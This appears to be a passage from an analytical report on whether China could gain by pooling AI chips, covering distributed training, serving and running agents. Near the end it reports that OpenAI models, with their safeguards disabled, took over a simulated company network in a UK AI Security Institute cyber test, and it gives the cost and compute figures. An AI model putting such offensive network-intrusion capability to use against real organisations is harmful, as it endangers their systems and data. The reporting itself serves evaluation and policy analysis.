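Chinese organisations have reported training models efficiently across long distances. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips over 120 kilometres of fibre. The training exceeded 95 percent of single-site efficiency, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Successfully Completes the Pilot Commercial Deployment* describes a trial with the same number of chips over a 500-kilometre loop between Tianjin and Beijing.

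The best-known claim is that data centres spread across 2,000 kilometres can work together at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single centre. Gizmodo reported the figure in December 2025, when China opened a test network linking 40 cities. Liu Yunjie, the network's director and chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, repeated it in October 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. He argues that better networks can make up for China's shortage of advanced chips by joining dispersed centres into "one immense supercomputer" (Ginger River Review's translation).

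The figure probably comes from *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that the same laboratory published in August 2025. The distance matches, and the white paper's best result is 97.95 percent. The connection isn't certain, because Particle News reports about 16 seconds per training step in the publicised test, while every step in the white paper took at least 54 seconds.

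Zhou and colleagues trained a 101-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, on 24 Nvidia H20 chips. They compared the training speed with all the chips at one site to the speed with the chips divided between two.

| Arrangement of the 24 chips | Samples per step | Seconds per step | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 100% |
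| Two sites | 30 | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two sites, with other traffic on the link | 30 | 171.1 | 35% |
| The same, with capacity reserved for training | 30 | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, calculating and communicating at once | 30 | 64.4 | 94% |
| One site, larger steps | 128 | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two sites, larger steps | 128 | 214.8 | 98% |

The 98 percent figure comes from the last two rows. The model's layers are split between the sites like stages of an assembly line, so some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties during each step. Larger steps help because they spread that fixed delay over more work. Developers can't enlarge steps indefinitely, since beyond a certain size each extra sample improves the model less.

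The comparison with a single site is fair, but the test was tiny, since 24 H20s have less processing speed than four H100s. Slow chips also make a long link look better, because the data has more time to arrive before the chips need it. In another test, limiting the link to 400 megabits per second cut training speed by 63 percent, so even these few chips needed a faster link. If traffic grows in proportion to computation, 100,000 H100s in the same arrangement would need more than 11 terabits per second.

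Zhou and colleagues intend their system for companies that want to adapt an existing model with a few dozen chips over several days, not for training frontier models. The results are encouraging for that purpose. In the test with competing traffic, reserving network capacity restored almost all of the lost speed. They expect frontier developers to use identical chips in one place where possible, and to move servers to a nearby site if necessary.

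### Mixed chips and Huawei's clusters

A pooled Chinese project would have to combine different kinds of chips as well as distant sites. In a synchronous run, an H800 that finishes early must wait for a slower Huawei chip. The usual remedy is to give the faster chip more layers of the model, which requires accurate measurements of each chip's calculating speed, memory and links.

Zhou and colleagues added four Chinese-made BI150 cards to their 24 H20s. With 17 percent more cards, the system processed 11 percent more samples than the H20s had at a single site. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from several makers, identifies further obstacles, including incompatible software and different programs for exchanging data. The Nanhu Computing Framework tunes such mixtures of chips automatically, and the World Internet Conference (2025) presented it as able to train trillion-parameter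 models on several brands of chip. Chinese researchers are also reducing the need for clusters to wait for one another. *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, describes an asynchronous system in which clusters with different chips contribute their changes to the model at different paces.

Using only Huawei's chips would avoid mixing chips from different makers, but in 2025 Huawei's were weaker than Nvidia's in every respect that matters for training. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200. The B200 could do three times as many operations per second and read its memory two and a half times as fast. Huawei's new link between chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

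Huawei's software was another handicap. Developers described CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, as unstable and badly documented, and Huawei sent its own engineers to help large customers move their training code to it. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Blablová and Rahman calculated that Huawei's chips could together, in theory, perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, about 30 times Dean's figure for OpenAI's largest possible run in 2024. But they doubted that these chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, inference took many of them, and large Huawei clusters had poor utilisation. Pooling would end the division among developers and could free some chips from inference, but it might worsen utilisation by requiring larger clusters.

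Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Ascend 960 SuperPoD, announced in September 2026, joins thousands of processors to work like one computer, and Huawei says it can train models with 10 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* reports that several of these systems can form a cluster of 512,000 processors. The first Ascend 960 chips are due in early 2027, so these figures describe planned systems, not completed training runs.

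Completed runs have been much smaller. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training refines a model after the much larger job of learning from text. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training.

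By November China Telecom had trained a model entirely on Huawei's chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* that Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used for each token, and was trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the researchers redesigned the model to suit the processors. In DeepSeek's tests a 910C had about 60 percent of an H100's performance, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. Meituan's claimed run on 50,000 Chinese-made chips would have used about six times as many chips.

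China does have larger machines. Sugon 8000, completed in July 2026, holds 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors in one building in Zhengzhou, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). But many projects share it. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that it serves more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials and drug discovery. For developing large models, HK01 points instead to a new cluster of 10,000 chips in southern China, whose managers expect it to cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months.

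Chinese developers are still short of computing power. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main constraint. A larger share of China's chips would help MiniMax directly but leave fewer for every other developer.

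### The largest pool and the best model

Chinese developers have been catching up with American ones, though they should be far behind if the amount of compute in one project decided the quality of its models. The table compares the best Chinese or open-weight models with the best closed American ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports an analysis by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

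| Who measured the gap | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | about 3 months |

Raschka used a fixed set of tests and looked up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337 on December 3, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

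If training compute grows at its usual rate of four to five times a year, a gap of 93 days corresponds to about two thirds of the leader's training compute, or about half after also allowing for better methods. Yet at the end of 2025, all the chips that Chinese companies were known to own came to less than 60 percent of what OpenAI alone was using, and Moonshot shares those chips with many other companies. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources".

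Some of the closeness may come from the choice of tests. By September 2026 Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third on a well-known programming test but only tenth on a test of practical agent work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), although he said this ten weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. These comparisons also leave out American companies' unreleased models.

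Chip ownership has also been a poor predictor of rank within the United States. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was better at agentic tasks that July than any Google model then available, according to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Raschka found that Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, another of the five largest owners, was 175 days behind the leading closed models at release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

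These cases are better evidence against counting all of a parent company's chips as its AI lab's compute than against pooling chips in one project. DeepMind uses only part of Google's hardware and probably had about as much compute as OpenAI. Amazon likewise rents many of its chips to Anthropic. Meta is stronger evidence against relying on a single large run, because it increased its training cluster about sixfold between Llama 3 and Llama 4 and still didn't take the lead.

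Google's later results support the opposite view. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, and Google credited more compute and organisational investment (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Both increased together, so it's unclear from this result how much the compute contributed. Mertens and colleagues found more broadly that compute explained most of the differences among frontier models. But a strong model can also lead to a large pool of chips. Anthropic could rent more chips in 2026 because its models had raised its revenue.

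Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, makes the Chinese evidence even harder to interpret, because a developer that distils an American model benefits from the compute that trained it without owning those chips. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions, @IT reports. Release dates don't show how much Moonshot gained this way. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier, which left little time to distil that model, but Moonshot could have used the outputs of older ones.

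How much China would gain from pooling depends on why Moonshot is so close to the leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute should be 11 to 18 months behind, depending on whether it has access to equally good methods. If Moonshot has a tenth of the compute and is only three months behind because its own methods are unusually efficient, several times as many chips could put it ahead. If it is close mainly because it learns from American models, the same chips might do little more than close the three-month gap.

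## What pooling adds to serving many users

Because requests are independent, each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, run a copy of GLM-5.2 on eight chips. A million such chips could run 125,000 copies, whether the chips were in one place or a hundred. The number of users a country can serve therefore depends mainly on its total compute, as Heim argued. With a fixed stock of chips, pooling helps only if it keeps the chips busier or gives them more valuable work.

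### How chips produce an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A model first processes the whole prompt and produces one token of its answer (Xiang, Li and colleagues, *Aegaeon*, 2025). It then writes the rest one token at a time, using stored information about all the earlier text.

To generate each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits their speed. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and a group of chips can read 10 terabytes per second, each token takes at least 10 milliseconds, and one user gets at most 100 tokens per second. If the chips process 50 requests together, which is called batching, each reading of the parameters serves all 50, and total output can approach 5,000 tokens per second. Batching therefore makes each answer much cheaper on a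 busy service than on a quiet one.

The chips must also hold the text of every request in the batch. In an example from *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026), the same memory can hold either 16 requests of 64,000 tokens or 128 requests of 8,000. Operators often reserve room for the longest request, although 80 percent of requests in a Microsoft data set fit within 2,000 tokens. A service with enough traffic can send long and short requests to separate groups of chips.

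Linking cheap chips can allow larger batches. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) compared a conventional server with a group of cheaper chips joined by fast links. When running a 70-billion-parameter model, the linked chips handled 92 requests at once, against the server's 32, and produced more than twice as many tokens per dollar. The cheaper chips were worse value when used singly. But the links join chips within one system, so a single company can get the whole benefit. Much larger systems may add little to serving. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) judge that Huawei's 8,192-chip system helps training much more than it lowers the cost of each token.

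Distance barely affects the wait for an answer. A round trip through 2,000 kilometres of fibre takes about 20 milliseconds, while Chinese services took an average of 1.26 seconds to produce their first token in August 2026. That average comes from CAICT, a state research institute, as reported in IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026).

Chips in Inner Mongolia can therefore serve users in Shanghai. Global Times reports that computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure for the first phase of Colossus, the lower price saves about 10 cents per chip per hour, only 5 percent of the $2 hourly rental price that DeepSeek assumed in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

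### How much spare capacity one pool saves

Demand varies from moment to moment, so a service needs more chips than it uses on average. If requests arrive independently and need L units of capacity on average, demand typically strays from the average by about √L. An operator that wants to answer almost every request promptly keeps b√L units spare, with b around 3. If n equal pools share the same demand, each needs b√(L/n) spare, and together they need

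n × b√(L/n) = b√(nL)

The table uses L = 1,000,000 and b = 3.

| Number of equal pools | Average demand on each | Total spare capacity | Spare as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 6,700 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 95,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 950,000 | 95% |

Merging five large firms would save about 3,700 units in a million, or less than half a percent, because most random ups and downs in demand already cancel out within each firm. The saving is large only when the separate pools are very small.

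Alibaba Cloud's own fleet was divided into very small pools. About 94 percent of the 779 models it offered received 1.35 percent of requests but occupied 17.7 percent of its 30,000 chips, or about seven chips per model. Sharing those chips was difficult because models take a long time to write answers. If each model gets a request every 27 seconds and needs 17 seconds to answer it, almost half the models are busy at any moment. A system that waits for one model to finish its answer before loading another can therefore serve fewer than three models per chip.

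Xiang and colleagues built a system that can switch models partway through an answer, which let each chip serve up to seven models. In a trial with several dozen models, it cut the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213. If Alibaba achieved the same percentage reduction across all its rarely used models, it would free about 4,400 of its 30,000 chips without help from the government or another company.

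### Daily peaks and idle chips

The formula assumes that users act independently, but most people in a country are awake at the same time. Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's services used 278 servers at their peak and about 227 on average. The peak was 23 percent above the average, far more than the fraction of a percent saved by merging large firms. Merging with a competitor would not flatten the peak if its users kept the same hours. China has one official time zone, so foreign customers could do more to fill the quiet hours than a second Chinese service could.

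DeepSeek avoided much idle time on its own by moving servers to research and training at night, The Decoder reported. Other fleets have more idle capacity. *ROSE* (2026) replayed a day of real requests on eight Nvidia H800s running a small model. Because the system had to be ready for peak demand, its processors averaged only 18.9 percent utilisation.

Ant Group found idle time on a larger scale. Shi and colleagues studied 1,100 of its chips that ran mostly little-used services, and calculated that other work could borrow up to 38 percent of their time. About 3,000 more chips received no requests. The company kept models on them for later tests and in case it needed to go back to an earlier version.

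Borrowing on that scale requires very fast handovers. The 38 percent figure depends on the original model returning in about five seconds, which is possible because the server keeps a copy in its ordinary memory. If the model took four minutes to reload, less than 8 percent of the time would be available. A typical idle period lasted about a minute, and the owner needed each chip back 99 times a day on average. However, periods of more than an hour made up 59 percent of the idle time. A national platform could use many of these longer periods, but to use the short ones it would need software on each server as fast as Ant Group's.

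If all of China's chips had this much spare time and Beijing filled it with useful work, their output would rise by about 60 percent. An eightfold American advantage in chips would then become a fivefold advantage in the number of answers produced. The gap would return to eightfold if American companies did the same.

Cloud companies already get some of this gain. *SageServe* (2025) tested a system that forecasts demand and shares work among three regions. On a week of real requests, the system used 25 percent fewer chip-hours and freed capacity that the cloud company could rent out. Rising rental prices in 2026 gave every owner a stronger reason to free up chips this way.

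Chips that owners keep to themselves cannot be rented to other users. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that Chinese state companies and government agencies have often run their own small data centres, which allocate work less efficiently than large clouds. She cites CAICT data that put the "cloud utilization rate" at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. This rate probably measures how much organisations rely on clouds, not how busy the chips are. The government could pool much of this scattered capacity by moving its own agencies to commercial clouds, which the current five-year plan encourages. Idle state-backed data centres could add more capacity.

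Official figures suggest that China has less idle capacity. The industry ministry put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4 percent in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Corvino's estimate of Chinese demand assumed that only 20 percent of AI chips were working at any moment. Both could be right if the ministry counts a chip as used once a customer has reserved it, which would include Ant Group's 3,000 chips without requests.

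### Token counts and shortages

China's best-known measure of AI use is its official token count. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that daily use grew from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) noted that no independent data was available to check his figures. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives a total for 2025 that averages 58 trillion a day.

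The state institute CAICT estimated that China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, while CCID, another state institute, counted just over 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). The institutes may have included different services.

There is no comparable total for the United States, but Google publishes its own figures. In May 2026 it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. By October the service it sells to software developers was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

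| What the count covers | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| China, National Data Administration | March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| China, CCID | June 2026 | 175 trillion |
| China, CAICT | June 2026 | 500 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | about 105 trillion |
| Google, service for developers | October 2026 | about 46 trillion |

Google alone was processing three quarters as much as China, according to China's official March total, but by CAICT's count China was processing almost five times as much as Google.

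Neither comparison shows which country gets more value from AI. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token totals mostly reflect computing effort. Even as a measure of effort they are rough, because processing a token takes more computing on a large model than on a small one. On the day DeepSeek described, it processed 776 billion tokens, but about 44 percent of them were parts of prompts that it had already processed and stored.

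DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check on the Chinese totals. Its servers handled about 430 million tokens per chip that day. At that rate, China's March total would take about 330,000 H800s, and CAICT's June total almost 1.2 million. An H800 has about the same processing speed as an H100, and China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025. The larger total would have left little computing power for training unless models had come to need much less of it to run, as many probably had.

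Demand exceeds supply in both countries. Even Google launched Gemini 4 Argon with limited capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. In China, CAICT found that the average price of tokens had nearly doubled in 2026 after a two-year price war. The average wait for the first token rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 in August 2026, though CAICT attributes this partly to larger models and longer prompts. The foreign models it monitored cost almost nine times as much as Chinese ones and took even longer to start answering, at 2.08 seconds. If Chinese companies merged, the shortage would remain, but the government would have more control over who had to wait.

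### Who gets served first

Companies mostly serve the customers who pay. A government might want to guarantee capacity for the army, hospitals or factories, but keeping 5 percent of a million chips idle for them would take 50,000 out of use, more than 13 times as many as merging five firms would save.

It would be cheaper to let other customers use those chips until an urgent request arrived. Ant Group's system does this by pausing less urgent jobs and resuming them later. In four-hour tests on one server, Shi and colleagues found that pausing jobs produced 22 percent more output from the borrowed chip time than cancelling and restarting them. The typical urgent request still received its first token in under a fifth of a second, but the slowest 1 percent took 10 seconds or more. That delay would probably be too long for an air-defence unit, though a hospital could accept it when summarising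 records.

A government could buy this kind of priority from several cloud companies without taking control of their chips. Full control would help mainly in an emergency that needed more capacity than the contracts covered. But it would take away ordinary customers' choice to pay for faster service or move to a competitor. That choice is valuable, since CAICT found that the same open-weight model could run almost twice as fast on one Chinese platform as on another. Part of the difference may come from smaller batches, which give each user a faster answer but reduce each chip's total output.

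### From users to more chips

Taking chips away from paying customers can also leave less money to buy new chips. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with heavy demand for AI services. Its parent company, Alphabet, still had a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, largely because of spending on AI infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. Customers' payments covered part of the new capacity and gave investors a reason to finance the rest.

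Serving more users brings in less money in China than in the United States. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay for AI video, but that text services earn little at home and foreign demand drives growth. Still, Liu said that in early 2026 a few developers had earned more in 20 days than in all of 2025. Export controls also make it hard for Chinese companies to use their revenue to buy more of the best chips. China might therefore give up fewer future chips than the United States would by moving compute from customers to a national project, as long as it kept serving paying foreign customers.

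More users also give a developer more data about which answers people accept and which tasks fail. Interconnects observed that the benefit may be modest. Chinese developers miss much of this data because they release open-weight models, which companies can run on their own servers. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models.

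## What pooling adds to running autonomous agents

A company can start as many agents as its chips will support, without waiting for customers to send requests. The number it can run is

agents = compute assigned to agents / compute each agent uses

Pooling doesn't raise the number of agents a country can run, but it lets one organisation put more of them on one task. In country A, where five firms have equal shares of the compute, no firm can run more than a fifth of the country's agents. Whether this limit is a handicap depends on the task.

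### From chips to agents

In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, Dean predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6 percent of its compute. The forecast dates from April 2025 and depends on models and chips that did not yet exist.

The 6 percent is about 1 million H100-equivalents. Dean assumes the company meets this need with 10,000 specialised inference chips of its own design, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s. Memory then limits the number of copies. A model with 10 trillion parameters fills 5 terabytes, and Dean reserves another 1.8 for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the text the copies are working on. A copy with 20,000 tokens of text needs 25 gigabytes, so one chip can hold 440 copies. The chip has to read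 16 terabytes to write one more token for each copy, and it can do this 45 times a second.

The company could run far fewer copies at a much higher speed by spreading each model over ten chips and giving it only ten jobs at a time. The top two rows of the table show Dean's results for the two extremes, and the other rows apply his method to different assumptions.

| What 1,000 of the chips run | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
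|---|---|---|---|
| 10-trillion-parameter model, most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| The same model, highest speed | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |
| The same model, ten times as much text per copy | 44,000 | 45 | 2 million |
| 2-trillion-parameter model, same memory per copy | 600,000 | 45 | 27 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast cuts the company's total output by more than 90 percent. Longer texts also reduce output, which matters for agents because they accumulate text as they work. The smaller model helps only a little with long texts because the copies' text takes up most of the memory. In practice, a smaller model would usually need less memory for text too, so it would help more.

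Dean expects companies to compromise between the number of copies they run and the speed of each copy. His table for late 2027 has 600,000 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model, each producing 430 tokens per second. His summary rounds the number of copies up to a million.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from existing hardware instead. They estimate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, and multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. Because agents can work day and night, each supplies about as many hours a week as four full-time employees.

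However, hours are a poor measure of work done. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates 7 million for 2025, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is wide partly because a person's working day might correspond to 240,000 tokens, based on the speed of human thought, or to as many as 8 million, based on GPT-5's usage on software tasks.

### Separate jobs across an economy

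Agents that check invoices, answer letters or repair software mostly work on unrelated jobs, so the number a country can run depends on its total compute, as RAND argued about "AI employees". If the United States had 75 percent of Li and Bye's capacity and China 9 percent, close to the two countries' estimated shares of compute at the end of 2025, the United States could run 25 to 128 million frontier agents and China 3 to 15 million, a gap that pooling would not narrow.

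China's real share of the agents is probably smaller, because H100-equivalents understate how much better the newest chips are at running them. In Nvidia's results on an independent test, one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and one H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Epoch AI's model estimates an eightfold difference, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. That is still far more than the difference in peak processing speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the new capacity came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300. China's known stock consists mainly of older Nvidia chips and Huawei chips.

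A country with few chips can run more agents by choosing a model that needs less computing power. With 9 percent of the capacity, China could run about 170 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, more than the United States could run on frontier models. But American companies could run about 1.4 billion agents on the same model. Agents that use less computing power may also fail at jobs that better ones can do, and even the best still fall short of human staff. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

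Efficiency gains help the smaller country more over time. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the compute needed falls as fast as the price, then in about ten months a country with an eighth of its rival's chips will be able to run as many agents of today's quality as its rival can run now. By then its rival will have better agents, or many more of them.

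Many agents' jobs can also wait until night, which gives each firm one more way to use idle chips without merging.

### Many agents on one problem

Some problems are too big for one agent but divide into parts that build on one another. One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that went unproven for more than 350 years. In September 2026 a team of Anthropic's agents completed the first full proof of it that a computer can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 11 days and included proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

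In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents instead of dozens, and they finished in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they used a third of the roughly 6 billion output tokens that the earlier team had needed. The larger team was only one reason for the improvement, because Anthropic also used a newer model and gave the agents 47 results that the earlier team had already proved.

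*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how one lead agent directed 999 others. It first divided 60 statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes it set aside 47 statements that looked too hard and moved almost all the agents to the 10 easier ones that remained, which took about 70 minutes. Near the end it put about 750 agents on a single theorem, although one agent had earlier estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1 percent. They broke the theorem into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved it 18 minutes before the whole proof was complete.

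A single project has a real advantage in being able to move most of its workforce to whatever is holding up the rest. Five competing firms could do the same only if they agreed to share their work. But running such a team takes little compute. At Nvidia's rate of 57.5 agents per chip, 1,000 agents would occupy about 17 GB300s. Even if Anthropic's agents each needed 50 times as much hardware, they would fit on fewer than 1,000 chips, and Anthropic was using more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Any of A's five firms could run such a team alone. Pooling would matter for a problem that could keep millions of agents usefully busy.

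Teams of that size would be much harder to coordinate. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing capacity. For the team of 1,000, it gave each agent a separate virtual machine and provided a shared database where agents could claim tasks and leave notes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle to work as equals without a clear hierarchy. This favours a single project over an alliance of firms. The project's chips could still be spread across several sites, because agents can coordinate through short notes and shared files, whereas chips in a training run exchange terabytes.

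A state could also switch a large training pool to running agents for a while, though this would delay its next model. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects that the hardware used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it.

### Tasks that need very few chips

Some strategically valuable work needs so little compute that it isn't limited by a state's total compute or by whether its chips are pooled. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

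GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, $168 pays for 84 chip-hours. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 could supply that many chip-hours in about a sixth of a second.

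Breaking into a real company would be harder. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, a British official warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But even if a real operation needed a thousand times as much compute, that compute would cost only $168,000.

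The quality of the model mattered more than the amount of compute. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Pooling could therefore help a state train a capable enough model some months sooner, but the state could then run it on very few chips. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports the institute's view that open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, so a state with no frontier developer might not have to wait long either.

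Defence probably takes more compute than attack. An attacker can concentrate on one network, while thousands of companies and public bodies each have to find and repair the weaknesses in their own. The defenders' agents would be doing separate jobs, so their number would depend on the country's total compute.

### Agents that do AI research

The strongest case for pooling agents is AI research, where a small lead could grow because better models make better researchers.

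However, research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner who doubles every input can double output, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. If progress rises with the square root of effort, four times the effort would make research twice as fast. If A's five firms share nothing, merging them would then give one project five times the effort of each firm, and it would progress √5, or about 2.2, times as fast.

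The gain is smaller if the firms already learn from one another. If each can use a fraction f of the other four firms' work, it benefits from the effort of 1 + 4f firms, and the merged project is

√(5 / (1 + 4f))

times as fast.

| Share of the others' work that each firm can use | Speed of the merged project relative to each firm |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
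| All | 1.0 |

The square root is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true relationship between effort and progress for AI agents. Merging firms that share nothing would make research 1.7 times as fast under a cube root, and five times as fast if progress rose in proportion to effort.

A state that pools a smaller total can also fall behind if findings spread among its rival's firms but don't reach it. Country B can match A's best firm by putting 20 of its 25 units into one project. But if A's firms can each use a quarter of one another's work and none of it reaches B, A's best firm has the equivalent of 40 units and does research 1.4 times as fast as B's project. To keep up, B would have to learn about as much from A's firms as they learn from one another.

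### Are researchers or experiments the bottleneck?

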